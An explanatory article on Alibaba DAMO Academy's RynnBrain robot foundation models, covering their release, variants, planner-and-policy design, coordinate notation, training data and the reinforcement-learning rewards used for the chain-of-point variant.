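# RynnBrain: Alibaba DAMO Academy's open-source foundation model for robots

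## What Alibaba released and what a robot foundation model does

RynnBrain is a family of open AI models for robots that Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, published in February 2026. The models take a written instruction and pictures or video from a robot's cameras, and they produce text that gives an answer about the scene, the position of an object in it, or the next step of a task. They do not drive motors, so a separate model has to turn each step into movement. This is why people in the field call a model like RynnBrain the robot's "brain". The more formal name is an embodied foundation model, meaning a large general model that developers can adapt to many robot tasks. "Embodied" describes AI that acts through a physical body.

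Alibaba set up DAMO Academy (short for Discovery, Adventure, Momentum and Outlook) in October 2017 to run research laboratories around the world, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Launches Global Research Program for Cutting-edge Technology Development* (2017). At the time, the company expected to spend more than $15 billion on research and development over three years.

*达摩院开源具身大脑基模RynnBrain,首次让机器人拥有时空记忆* (勃潺, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, lists three open robotics releases from the academy that came before RynnBrain: RynnEC, a model for understanding the robot's surroundings; RynnRCP, a protocol for passing data between robots and models; and WorldVLA, which combines a model that outputs robot movements with one that predicts how a scene will change.

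DAMO's code repository on GitHub gives 9 February 2026 as the release date for the code and the weights (the numbers that training produces, which for practical purposes are the model). Alibaba announced the models the next day, 10 February, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Robot ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026). *RynnBrain* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a technical report dated 17 February, describes the training and the tests. The model card, the page that accompanies the download on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, dates the weights 2 February (Dang, Guo and colleagues, *RynnBrain*, 2026). That may have been the day of a private upload, or it may be a mistake. The GitHub date fits the announcement better.

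### Seven models, counted two ways

DAMO did not train RynnBrain from nothing. It started from Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's open vision-language model of 2025. A vision-language model, or VLM, takes images or video along with text and produces text; it can describe a photograph or answer a question about a chart. DAMO trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL further on robot-related material, and then trained some of the results again for narrower jobs. The model card has these seven downloads:

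| Model | Starting point | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Base model, smallest |
| RynnBrain-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Base model |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Base model, largest |
| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Written reasoning that marks places in the video as it goes |
| RynnBrain-Plan-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Planning tasks in which a robot handles objects |
| RynnBrain-Plan-30B-A3B | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | The same, on the largest base |
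| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Following route directions through a building |

The numbers in the model names give parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, in billions. "30B-A3B" denotes a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token (a fragment of text or image). It therefore does roughly as much computation as a 3-billion-parameter model, but it needs enough memory for all 30 billion because any of them may be needed for the next token.

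The total of seven models has caused some confusion. A Caixin photo caption describes a series of seven, but the article refers to RynnBrain "along with seven open-source models", which reads like eight. 勃潺 and the table both give seven. In the technical report, Dang and colleagues also reach seven by counting three base sizes and four specialised variants, namely CoP, Nav, Plan and RynnBrain-VLA, which moves a robot arm. They count Plan once, although it comes in two sizes. The download list happens to reach the same total because it counts both sizes of Plan and omits VLA.

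The weights of RynnBrain-VLA seem never to have been published. Dang and colleagues write in the report that they have released all code, model checkpoints (saved sets of weights) and benchmarks. But Dang, Guo and colleagues' project page, also titled *RynnBrain* (2026), names only Plan, Nav and CoP as specialised models at release. By May DAMO had added a fourth base size, which brought the number of downloadable models to eight, but the list in Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain 4B* still has no VLA entry. In July, the model card for the successor, RynnBrain 1.1 (Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain1.1 9B*), advertised RynnBrain-VLA's work on three real robots but offered only three base models for download.

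The omission matters more for checking DAMO's results than for everyday use. Nobody outside DAMO can repeat the report's arm trials with the exact model used in them. But Dang and colleagues tuned the February version of RynnBrain-VLA on recordings from one kind of arm, a Franka Emika, so a laboratory with other hardware would have had to train its own version anyway.

DAMO published the files on Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site. They are under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone run, change, redistribute and sell the models without paying. Anyone who redistributes the files must include the licence text and existing notices, and must mark the files they have changed. The licence also covers any patents the contributors hold on their contributions, and it comes with no warranty. The report's statement of what the team released does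 not mention the training data, which consists of nearly 20 million samples, partly from video that DAMO collected itself.

### A planner and a controller

In the robot systems DAMO envisions, a high-level model looks at the scene, identifies what is relevant and chooses the next step. A low-level policy then carries out that step. In robotics, a policy maps the robot's current sensor readings to its next movement. Chinese engineers often call the high-level model the cerebrum and the policy the cerebellum. Zhao Deli, who heads DAMO's embodied intelligence laboratory, used the same analogy when he announced RynnBrain.

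The low-level part is usually a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes images and an instruction, as a VLM does, but outputs robot movements instead of words. A VLA could in principle do the whole job alone, and some companies are pursuing that approach. The argument against it, as 勃潺 reports from the announcement, is that recordings of robots doing things are scarce, unlike text and pictures, and a VLA trained on few of them tends to fail in unfamiliar settings. A model built from a VLM generalises better but has no training in movement. Splitting the work lets each model handle the tasks its training data supports.

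Take a robot arm at a laid table, and a person who asks it to put the cup right of the plate.

The planner, here RynnBrain-Plan, receives the request, the conversation so far, including its own earlier steps, and recent frames from the robot's camera. This is egocentric video, meaning video from the viewpoint of whoever is acting. The training prompt in Dang and colleagues' appendix requires the reply to be one complete sentence that describes the next action and includes a frame number and coordinates. The coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 1000 both across and down the picture, so (500, 500) is the middle of the frame whatever the camera's resolution. The planner marks an object with two points, at opposite corners of a box around it, and an area, such as a free patch of table, with a single point.

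The place where the robot should take hold is also marked with a single point, called an affordance point. An affordance here is a spot suited to an action, such as a handle for pulling or a button for pressing. The first reply might then amount to "pick up the cup in frame 12, inside the box from (310, 420) to (380, 540), by the point (372, 480) on its handle" (the numbers are invented). Tying words to a particular frame and to positions in it is called grounding, and DAMO put most of its effort into this ability.

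The policy, RynnBrain-VLA, then receives the planner's sentence with its coordinates, the frame from the start of the step, the current pictures from three cameras, and a reading of the arm's state. It outputs only a short run of movement commands, which the arm executes before the policy runs again on fresh pictures. Dang and colleagues built the policy on the smallest base model, the 2B, to keep the delay between picture and movement short. The planner can be larger because it runs only once per step.

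Once the cup is in the gripper, the planner runs again with a new picture and a conversation that now includes picking up the cup. Its next sentence is therefore about placing the cup, with an area point on the bare tabletop beyond the plate's right edge. The policy receives that point and moves the arm there.

The policy doesn't need the wording of the request, because the planner converts a phrase like "right of the plate" into a point in the image before the arm moves. This makes the policy's task simpler, since "right" can depend on the point of view. In one of DAMO's test tasks, the robot must distribute tableware among three people, with each cup on that person's right. For someone sitting opposite the camera, that is the left of the image. The planner has to work out which side is meant.

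The drawback is that the planner's mistakes carry over to the policy. If the planner marks the wrong cup, even a good policy will grasp the wrong one. A correct plan can also fail because the gripper slips and drops the cup. Asking a model questions about video tests only the planner. A trial with a real arm tests both the planner and the policy, but someone still has to work out which one caused a failure.

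The boundary between the two parts also differs between variants. RynnBrain-Nav, the route-following model, outputs one of four commands at each moment: go forward 30 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left, turn 15 degrees right, or stop. Another system still has to turn the wheels or move the legs, but it has much less to do than when the command is to pick up a cup.

### The gaps DAMO set out to fill

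Dang and colleagues single out two robot "brains" that came before RynnBrain. RoboBrain 2.0 combined understanding, locating and planning in a single VLM, and Robix was designed to make exchanges between robot and person more natural during a task. The researchers then list three shortcomings of such models.

One problem is that the models understand first-person scenes only narrowly. Their developers trained them on a few types of task or input, so they become unreliable in a cluttered real room. DAMO addressed this by using broader training material, which includes counting objects, reading labels and signs, judging distances, and answering detailed questions about single objects in a video.

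Earlier models also do their spatial reasoning over still images. This may be enough for an arm bolted to a table, but a robot that drives from room to room needs to find things that are no longer in view. In one of the report's examples, the model watches a kitchen video and is asked where the camera wearer put a steel container. The right answer is "on the table", which the model can only get from an earlier moment in the recording. DAMO calls the use of earlier frames and earlier conversation "spatiotemporal memory". In its announcement, it gave the example of a robot that interrupts task A to do task B, then resumes A where it stopped.

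The remaining complaint is about plans written only in text, which can refer to a cup that is not there or fail to specify which of three identical cups to use. Dang and colleagues attribute hallucinations and physically impossible plans to planning this way, so they have RynnBrain put coordinates into the plan itself. Coordinates can also be wrong, but a person can spot a wrong point by looking at the frame, and the policy has exact positions to work from.

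This is a company's account of its competitors' weaknesses, and those weaknesses closely match the features of its own product. DAMO's own figures suggest that the gaps are real but uneven. On its test of finding a described object in a video, the 7-billion-parameter RoboBrain 2.0 scored 18.6 out of 100 and RynnBrain-8B scored 81.6. Plain Qwen3-VL-8B, which is not a robot model, scored 62.8, so a good part of the ability to locate things in video evidently existed before DAMO began.

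DAMO said that RynnBrain had set records on 16 open benchmarks for embodied AI, ahead of Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 and Nvidia's Cosmos Reason 2. Both 勃潺 and Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba (阿里巴巴) DAMO Academy Releases RynnBrain Embodied AI Model*, reported the claim in those terms. DAMO also said that the 30B model, which has 3 billion active parameters, outperformed a 72-billion-parameter rival. Crystal Liu was more cautious in Alibaba's English-language statement, written for the company's news site Alizila. Liu claimed state-of-the-art results "across major benchmarks" without giving a number, and described RynnBrain as "competitive with" the same Google and Nvidia models.

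## How RynnBrain represents objects, places and time

RynnBrain's base models use the architecture of Qwen3-VL, but DAMO changed the training data and the form of the answers. Alibaba's Qwen team therefore designed most of the process that turns a camera image into a written answer, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes it in more detail than Dang and colleagues do.

### From frames to tokens

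A language model processes a sequence of tokens, each of which is a long list of numbers inside the network. A picture has to take the same form before the model can use it. A vision encoder turns the picture into such lists, and a small network called the merger converts them to the length the language model uses. The language model then processes them together with the written question and produces its answer one token at a time.

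The encoder is SigLIP-2, a pretrained image model, with 300 million parameters in the 2B model and 400 million in the larger models. The encoder divides the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each. The merger combines the lists for four neighbouring squares into one visual token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels. A 1280 by 720 picture at full size becomes about 900 tokens. The encoder takes video frames two at a time, and each pair produces as many tokens as one picture.

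The encoder's early layers capture details such as edges and texture, and its later ones capture more of what an object is, so passing on only the last layer's output can lose fine detail. Qwen3-VL therefore also takes the output of three different levels of the encoder, converts each with its own merger, and adds the results to the visual tokens inside the first three layers of the language model. This doesn't lengthen the sequence, because the results are added to existing tokens. The idea comes from *DeepStack* (2024), which reports gains on tests of reading charts and documents. DeepStack took its extra detail from larger copies of the picture, whereas Qwen3-VL takes it from inside the encoder. The technique ought to help a robot with things like a cup's handle or a small label, though Dang and colleagues did not test its contribution separately.

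### Position and time

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, compares tokens with one another, but the comparison ignores their order unless information about position is added. Qwen3-VL adds it with rotary position embedding, which groups the numbers representing a token into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, their positions affect the result only through the difference between their angles, which depends on how far apart the tokens are. Pairs that rotate quickly separate neighbouring tokens well but soon come full circle, so the model also needs pairs that rotate slowly to separate distant tokens.

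Pictures and video need more than one position per token, so the multimodal version, MRoPE, gives every token three, for time, height and width. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) explains that all the tokens in a frame share the same time position, while the other two positions give each token's row and column. For a word, all three positions are the same number.

The first version of MRoPE gave each of the three axes its own block of pairs. One axis ended up with mostly quick rotations and another with mostly slow ones, which hurt performance on long videos. Qwen3-VL uses the "interleaved" MRoPE that Dang and colleagues mention, which assigns the pairs in turn (time, height, width, time, and so on) so that every axis gets both quick and slow rotations. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists two methods that instead reserve the slow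 rotations for time, and another that divides the axes among the network's attention heads, the units that make the comparisons.

Qwen3-VL also writes the time as text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of video frames. Its predecessor tied time positions to elapsed time, which produced very large and widely spaced numbers in long videos. Dang and colleagues' description of the training recipe mentions only position embeddings that encode frame order, so it is unclear whether RynnBrain's training kept the written timestamps.

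RynnBrain's answers refer to time by frame number, counting from 0. Frame 12 is six seconds into a clip sampled at two frames per second, but twelve seconds in at one frame per second. The robot's software therefore has to keep the list of frames it sent to look up which moment an answer refers to.

### Coordinates in the answer

The model can mark five kinds of thing in a picture:

| What it marks | Form of the answer |
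|---|---|
| Object | Two opposite corners of a box |
| Area, such as free space on a shelf | A series of points inside it |
| Affordance point | One point |
| Trajectory, the path of a movement | Up to 10 points in order |
| Grasp | Four corners of a tilted rectangle for the gripper |

All of these use the 0 to 1000 scale. For video, the model first gives the number of the frame in which the object is clearest or the movement begins, then the coordinates within that frame. For a single picture, it omits the frame number. The model outputs grasps only for single pictures, and RynnBrain 1.1 replaces the grasp rectangle with a different format.

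Each coordinate is the pixel position divided by the picture's width or height, then multiplied by 1000. For example, take a box that runs from pixel (320, 180) to pixel (640, 540) in a frame 1280 pixels wide and 720 high. Its left edge is 320/1280 × 1000 = 250 and its top edge is 180/720 × 1000 = 250. Its right edge is 640/1280 × 1000 = 500 and its bottom edge is 540/720 × 1000 = 750. The model would write the box as (250, 250), (500, 750).

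The Qwen team adopted this scale for Qwen3-VL, after using other coordinates in Qwen2.5-VL, to make answers more reliable across pictures of different sizes and shapes. Rounding loses little precision, since one unit in the 1280-by-720-pixel frame is 1.28 pixels wide and 0.72 pixels high. But a unit here is wider than it is high, so a box of 250 by 250 units is a rectangle of 320 by 180 pixels. Anyone measuring distances or angles has to convert to pixels first.

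The coordinates are also two-dimensional, so a point gives a direction from the camera but not a distance, and the arm needs both. The depth has to come from another part of the robot, such as a depth camera or a policy that has learned to estimate it. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), the technical report on the successor, describes added training data with 3D positions as a first step towards addressing this limitation. All the points in a trajectory must also belong to its starting frame. In one of Dang and colleagues' examples, the model has to move chopsticks from a container to a metal rack. It finds the chopsticks in frame 2 and marks the rack in frame 5, but it draws the whole path in frame 2.

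Users can also use the notation in questions, for example to ask what an object is for by giving a frame number and a box instead of describing it. Another example question is how far apart two objects are, with one boxed in frame 0 and the other in frame 2, and the expected answer is 1.02 metres. The objects don't have to appear in the same frame, and when they don't, the model has to account at least roughly for how the camera moved between frames.

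### One loss for words and numbers

Training consists of showing the model a question with its correct answer and adjusting the parameters so that the correct answer becomes more probable. Dang and colleagues use the standard loss (the quantity that training reduces) for language models:

$$\text{loss} = -(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n)$$

At each position in the answer, the model gives every possible token a probability, based on the picture or video and all the text before that position. Here $p_1$ is the probability it gives to the correct first token, $p_2$ to the correct second token, and so on up to the last of the $n$ tokens. A correct token given a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss, and one given 0.1 adds 2.30.

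Coordinates fit into this formula because they are whole numbers within a fixed range, so the model can choose "250" from a finite list just as it chooses the word "cup". A model that produced exact decimal positions would need a separate output and a second loss for distance, and its developers would have to decide how much weight to give each loss. With a single loss, a sentence that names an object and gives its position is one sequence of tokens.

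The disadvantage is that this loss takes no account of nearness. If the correct number is 250, a model that favours 251 gets no more credit than one that favours 900. It has to pick up from many examples that 251 is almost right. (In the later reinforcement training of RynnBrain-CoP, DAMO does score some kinds of answer by distance.)

Qwen3-VL, the model RynnBrain started from, already gave boxes and points on the 0 to 1000 scale, and its training data even included labels such as "graspable" and "pressable". DAMO mainly added a fixed notation that ties coordinates to a video frame, and extra shapes for paths and grasps. RynnBrain's "discrete coordinate tokens" are therefore a smaller departure from Qwen3-VL than from the conventional vision-language models Dang and colleagues contrast them with, which they describe as writing positions as free text. Dang and colleagues don't say whether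 each number is a single token or is spelled out in digits, though the loss works in both cases.

### What the memory consists of

According to Zhang's account of the launch, RynnBrain was the first to bring spatiotemporal memory to robotics and lets a robot record and review earlier states.

In the technical report, RynnBrain's memory consists of earlier frames, which the robot's software keeps and sends to the model along with the new question. The frames become part of the context, the stretch of tokens that the model can take in at once. To answer the question about the steel container, the model can draw on every frame in that context. Dang and colleagues describe no database or map that the model writes to, and the model's parameters do not change while the robot works. If the software leaves out a frame, the model loses any information that appeared only in that frame, unless the text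 of the conversation mentions it.

Under this design, RynnBrain can resume an interrupted task, as in DAMO's launch example, only if software outside the model saves the frames and conversation from that task and sends them again. Dang and colleagues also treat lasting memory as separate, listing "memory modules" alongside the brain in their closing remarks on future robots.

The words "for the first time" are hard to defend. Robots have long built maps of rooms, and DAMO used such mapping software to make its own training data. Models could also already recall things from earlier in a video, since the Qwen team had trained Qwen3-VL on videos of up to two hours. DAMO did, however, train a model specifically to answer with a place in an earlier frame. This has an advantage over a map, which holds only what its designers chose to store. The model can use old frames to answer a question that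 nobody anticipated, such as what colour the lid was.

The disadvantage is that frames take up a lot of room. In DAMO's video tests, the software takes two frames per second and uses at most 512 frames. That covers 256 seconds, or a little over four minutes. For anything longer it spreads the 512 frames evenly over the whole video. There is also a limit on the total number of pixels, equal to 24,576 squares of 32 by 32, so more frames mean smaller frames. For widescreen video these settings work out roughly as follows:

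| Length of video | Frames used | Time between frames | Size of each frame in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60 | 0.5 seconds | 860 × 490 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 0.5 seconds | 430 × 240 |
| 4 minutes 16 seconds | 512 | 0.5 seconds | 295 × 165 |
| 10 minutes | 512 | 1.2 seconds | 295 × 165 |
| 1 hour | 512 | 7 seconds | 295 × 165 |

In the hour-long video, a hand could move a mug in three seconds without appearing in any frame. Loss of sharpness becomes a problem in shorter videos. A cup 80 pixels wide in the original 1280-pixel picture shrinks to about 18 pixels in the four-minute video, less than the width of one visual token. Its handle would be difficult to find, no matter how finely the coordinates can specify its position.

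These are test settings, not fixed limits of the model. Qwen3-VL accepts up to 262,144 tokens, and a video at DAMO's pixel limit fills less than a tenth of that. A user with enough computing power could send more frames or larger ones, but DAMO's video scores don't measure how well the model would handle them. When training the CoP and Nav variants, DAMO allowed up to 2,048 frames, about 17 minutes of video. It also limited the context to 16,384 tokens, so a video with that many frames gets at most eight tokens per frame.

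### The training data

Dang and colleagues list 19.89 million samples. A sample is usually a picture or video with a question and the right answer.

| Group | Subject | Samples (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| General | Ordinary pictures and videos | 4.80 |
| Understanding | Objects | 1.10 |
| | Space and distance | 2.50 |
| | Counting | 0.30 |
| | Reading text in a scene | 1.00 |
| | Tasks in egocentric video | 2.77 |
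| Locating | Objects | 1.20 |
| | Areas | 3.37 |
| | Affordance points | 1.13 |
| | Trajectories | 0.56 |
| | Grasps | 1.00 |
| Planning | Handling objects | 0.16 |

The general samples are meant to keep the model from losing the broad abilities it inherited. Understanding makes up 39 per cent of the total and locating 37 per cent. Planning makes up less than 1 per cent, although DAMO presents it as one of RynnBrain's four core abilities. This training came on top of Qwen3-VL's own pretraining, which used about 2.2 trillion tokens.

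The figures in the table are approximate. In their text, Dang and colleagues report fewer area samples (about 2.9 million) and affordance samples (about 0.74 million) than in their table, but more grasp samples (1.3 million). Elsewhere they put the total at over 20 million.

Most of the samples come from public datasets. DAMO made or labelled about 4.6 million itself, a little under a quarter of the total, though some of these use public video. The questions about reading text, for instance, use video from three public collections of everyday activities, two of them filmed entirely in first person.

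The share of video in the training data matters for the claim about memory, and it varies widely between tasks. DAMO made 300,000 samples for locating objects from egocentric material, and 228,000 of the area samples use video. Only 6,000 of more than a million affordance point samples use video, as do 6,000 of about half a million trajectory samples. The other affordance and trajectory samples are still pictures, so the model has no frame to choose. Its ability to find the right moment to press a button or start a movement must therefore come largely from what it learned about objects and areas.

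### Questions computed from a 3D reconstruction

People are slow and unreliable at judging distances from video, so DAMO used software to compute the answers to many of its spatial questions. DAMO began with indoor videos and photographs it had collected itself.

1. A program called MASt3R-SLAM works out from ordinary video where the camera was at each moment. It builds a point cloud, a 3D model of the room made of many separate points.
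2. Another step outlines the individual objects in the pictures and transfers the outlines to the point cloud, so that each object has its own group of points.
3. An algorithm called RANSAC finds the floor. It repeatedly fits a plane to a few random points and keeps the plane that agrees with the most other points. The software then turns the whole model so that the floor is level and heights make sense.
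4. Templates supply the questions, such as how far one object is from another or which of two is higher. The software calculates the answers from the points.

Suppose the nearest points of a table and a lamp lie at (1.0, 0.5, 0.7) and (2.2, 2.1, 0.7), in metres. They differ by 1.2 metres in one direction and 1.6 in the other, so the distance is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0 metres. Once the model of the room exists, the software can produce hundreds of questions like this with almost no extra work.

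This yielded 855,000 questions about videos and 272,000 about still pictures. The weak point is the reconstruction, because if the software misjudges the size of a room by 10 per cent, every distance in that room is wrong by 10 per cent and the model learns the wrong answers. Dang and colleagues mention no human check of this set and no comparison with tape measurements, so an answer such as 1.02 metres may be less exact than it looks.

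### Labels that people checked

To locate objects in egocentric video, DAMO used a series of existing models, with people handling the last step. Qwen2.5-VL first lists the objects in a video. Grounding DINO 1.5, a detector that searches for objects matching a text description, then draws boxes around them in selected frames. SAM2 traces each object's outline and follows it through the other frames. To limit near-duplicates, DAMO kept at most two objects of the same type per video.

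Alibaba's language model Qwen3 wrote two kinds of questions to go with the boxes. Simple questions identify an object by its type or position, while situational ones describe a need and leave the model to infer which object would meet it. People then reviewed the samples and removed the poor ones. Each remaining sample contains the video, the question, the correct box and the number of the frame where the object is clearest. A similar process, in which Qwen2.5-VL wrote both the questions and the answers, produced 712,000 questions about what objects are like.

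Human filtering, which can remove wrong boxes, cannot add objects that Qwen2.5-VL failed to list. The data will therefore lean towards things that model already recognised, and an odd tool or a half-hidden cable is likely to be missing. RynnBrain-Bench started from the same kind of egocentric indoor video and machine-written questions, which makes its scores harder to interpret.

People did more of the work where the answer was a matter of judgement. There were 6,000 video samples for affordance points and 6,000 for trajectories. For each sample, a language model wrote the instruction and a person marked the points. For text in scenes, annotators went through 85,324 short clips and recorded the wording, its outline, the first frame where it appears and the frame where it is easiest to read. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used those records to write 256,000 practical questions, such as which brand of sponge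 to use for cleaning up. Another 722,000 questions came from templates.

### Sharing the work among processors

The training samples vary greatly in length, from a single photograph with four numbers as its answer to a long video with a detailed description. DAMO trained the models on many graphics processors (GPUs) at once. Each GPU works through its own samples, and all of them have to finish before the next round can start, so one with several long videos leaves the others idle.

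DAMO's software estimates the length of every sample in advance and pools the samples for the round. It sorts them from longest to shortest and assigns each one to the GPU with the least work so far. For example, two GPUs might share six samples with lengths of 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units. If the first GPU gets the first three samples, it has 22 units of work and the other has 12, so the round takes 22. With DAMO's method, the first GPU gets 9, 5 and 3, the second gets 7, 6 and 4, and both finish after 17.

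The method also affected the loss. Averaging over all tokens would require the GPUs to exchange their token counts in every round. DAMO instead averages within each sample and then over the samples, whose number is fixed:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_b}{b}$$

In this formula, $b$ is the number of samples in the round, and $m_1$ to $m_b$ are the average losses per token in each sample. If that average covers only the answer, a box of 20 tokens carries as much weight as a description of 500, so each token in the box counts 25 times as much as one in the description. That would favour locating things precisely, though Dang and colleagues give only speed as their reason. With Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team had instead dropped its per-sample loss to balance text and pictures better.

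DAMO also saved memory by skipping the final calculation for visual tokens, which the model never has to predict. For the 30B model, it saved more by splitting the experts, parts of the network that each process only some of the tokens, between two GPUs. Alibaba Cloud calls the company's training software proprietary, but Dang and colleagues write that they have released their training framework as open source. "Proprietary" may just mean that DAMO built it in-house.

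Dang and colleagues report that the balancing and the new loss together doubled training efficiency without making training less stable. If the only waste had been GPUs waiting for the busiest one to finish, a doubling would mean that the busiest GPU had carried about twice the average load. That is believable, since the training mixture includes both single photographs and long videos. But the team publishes no timings and does not say what it compared the new method with, so the doubling remains DAMO's own estimate.

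## How the four specialised versions are trained

DAMO made the four specialised versions by training the base models further, a stage called post-training. The amount of new training data ranges from a few hundred examples for Plan to 750,000 video clips for Nav.

### CoP: reasoning that marks places

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which tends to help with harder questions. In chain-of-point reasoning (CoP), the model also gives frame numbers and coordinates for the objects and areas it mentions in those steps.

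In one of Dang and colleagues' examples, the instruction is to lift the patterned pillow on the far left of a sofa. Shortened, the model's output runs like this:

1. The sofa is in frame 7, at four points that the model lists.
2. There are two patterned pillows on it, inside the box (213, 185), (480, 489).
3. The instruction asks for the one on the far left, which has the box (213, 185), (480, 489).
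4. A soft object is best held by its main body.
5. Answer: the affordance point (347, 369) in frame 7.

The model gives the same box for the two pillows together as for the pillow on the left. It compares the pillows only in words, and the coordinates don't show where the rejected one was. A person can still check that the chosen box contains the correct pillow.

Dang and colleagues want this kind of reasoning because reasoning in text alone can drift from what the picture shows. They reject zooming in on parts of the image while reasoning, as some models do, because they think it does not carry over well to other tasks. They also reject generating new pictures along the way, as others do, because those pictures may show things that are not in the room, whereas coordinates at least refer to a frame the camera recorded.

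To make training examples, DAMO started with its existing questions about areas, affordance points and trajectories, which had correct answers but no reasoning. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger relative of RynnBrain's starting model, drafted the reasoning in words from the instruction and video frames. It put square brackets around anything that might need locating, such as "[white flower-patterned wallpaper]". An in-house DAMO model then classified each bracketed phrase as an object or an area.

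People then reviewed the larger model's reasoning and the classifications, chose the clearest frame for each phrase, and drew a box around each object or placed several points in each area. DAMO inserted the coordinates of these boxes and points into the reasoning. Going by the description, the model did not see the correct answer when it wrote its draft, so the reviewers also had to catch any reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

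DAMO used the finished examples for one pass of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer token by token, as in the base training. For the language part of the network, DAMO set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, to five times its value in the 8B model's base training. It left the vision encoder's rate unchanged. Dang and colleagues do not say how many examples there were.

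### Reinforcement learning with groups of five answers

As described earlier, this kind of fine-tuning gives a nearly correct coordinate no more credit than one on the other side of the picture. DAMO therefore added a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a formula scores them.

The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question, five in DAMO's case, and compares them with one another. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate what score to expect on each question. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory the second network would need.

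Each answer's score is its reward, $r_i$. GRPO turns it into an advantage, $A_i$, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_5)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_5)}$$

The full formula also adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the five rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, their mean is 0.6. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.28, so the standard deviation is √(0.28/5), or about 0.237.

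| Answer | Reward | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.27 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.42 |
| C | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.42 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.42 |
| E | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.69 |

(Some software divides by four instead of five when it computes the standard deviation, which makes all the advantages about a tenth smaller.) Training then makes answers A, B and C more probable and D and E less probable. Answer D was partly right, but it scored below the group's average.

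Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter. Rewards of 0.69, 0.67, 0.67, 0.65 and 0.62 would produce the same advantages, even though all five answers would be about equally good. If all five rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The quantity that training tries to increase is, for each question:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\ 0.8,\ 1.28)\,A_i\big) - 0.02\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

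Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function holds this ratio between 0.8 and 1.28, so there is no benefit in raising a good answer's probability above 1.28 times its old value or lowering a bad answer's below 0.8 times. This keeps one batch of five answers from changing the model too much. The last term, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, normally the one from which reinforcement learning started. It is multiplied by 0.02, which makes it a mild penalty.

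DAMO took the questions from the location data used in the base training. It scored candidate questions with the fine-tuned model and kept those with scores between 40 and 80 out of 100. Dang and colleagues say they wanted to remove noisy or ambiguous questions and those that need no real reasoning. The filter also suits GRPO, because questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong tend to produce five similar rewards. DAMO then added some questions on which the fine-tuned model had chosen the wrong frame.

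That left 30,000 samples. The model went through them ten times and wrote five answers per sample each time, for a total of about 1.5 million answers.

### The rewards for paths, points and areas

DAMO wrote a separate reward function for each kind of answer. Each function first divides the coordinates by 1000, so that positions run from 0 to 1.

For a trajectory, the software places the same number of evenly spaced points along the model's path and the correct path. It then computes the discrete Fréchet distance between them. A common way to picture this distance is a person walking along one path and a dog along the other. Both may pause, but neither may turn back. The distance, $D_F$, is the length of the shortest leash that lets both of them reach the end. The reward shrinks as the leash gets longer:

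$$r = e^{-\lambda D_F}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the reward shrinks as $D_F$ grows. Suppose the model draws a path with the right shape that is off by 0.05 throughout, so $D_F$ is 0.05. That is 50 on the model's usual scale, or 36 pixels if the error is vertical in a frame 720 pixels high. Dang and colleagues give no value for $\lambda$. If it were 10, the reward would be $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. With 1 it would be 0.95, and with 50 it would be 0.08.

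If the missing constant is small, its exact value matters less than those numbers suggest. The reward then falls almost linearly as the distance grows, and GRPO cancels the slope when it divides by the standard deviation. A large constant does have an effect, because only answers very close to the correct path then get a noticeable reward.

The reward depends on the widest gap between the predicted path and the correct one when both are followed from start to finish. A path that matches the correct one except for a 0.05 swing at one corner therefore gets about the same reward as one that is off by 0.05 all the way. This seems reasonable for a robot arm, which can knock over a glass with one wide swing. The order of the points also matters. The correct path drawn backwards scores badly because the two paths then start at opposite ends.

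The reward for affordance points has the same exponential form but uses a different distance. The software measures the distance from each of the model's points to the nearest correct point and takes the mean. It then does the same from each correct point to the nearest of the model's points, and averages the two means. For example, a drawer might have handles at (0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.5), with both marked in the correct answer. If the model marks only the left handle, the first mean is 0 because its point is exactly right. The distances from the two correct points to the model's point are 0 and 0.4, so the second mean is 0.2. The final distance is 0.1, so missing a handle lowers the reward even though the model marked nothing incorrectly. When there is one correct point and the model gives one point, as in the pillow example, the result is just the distance between them.

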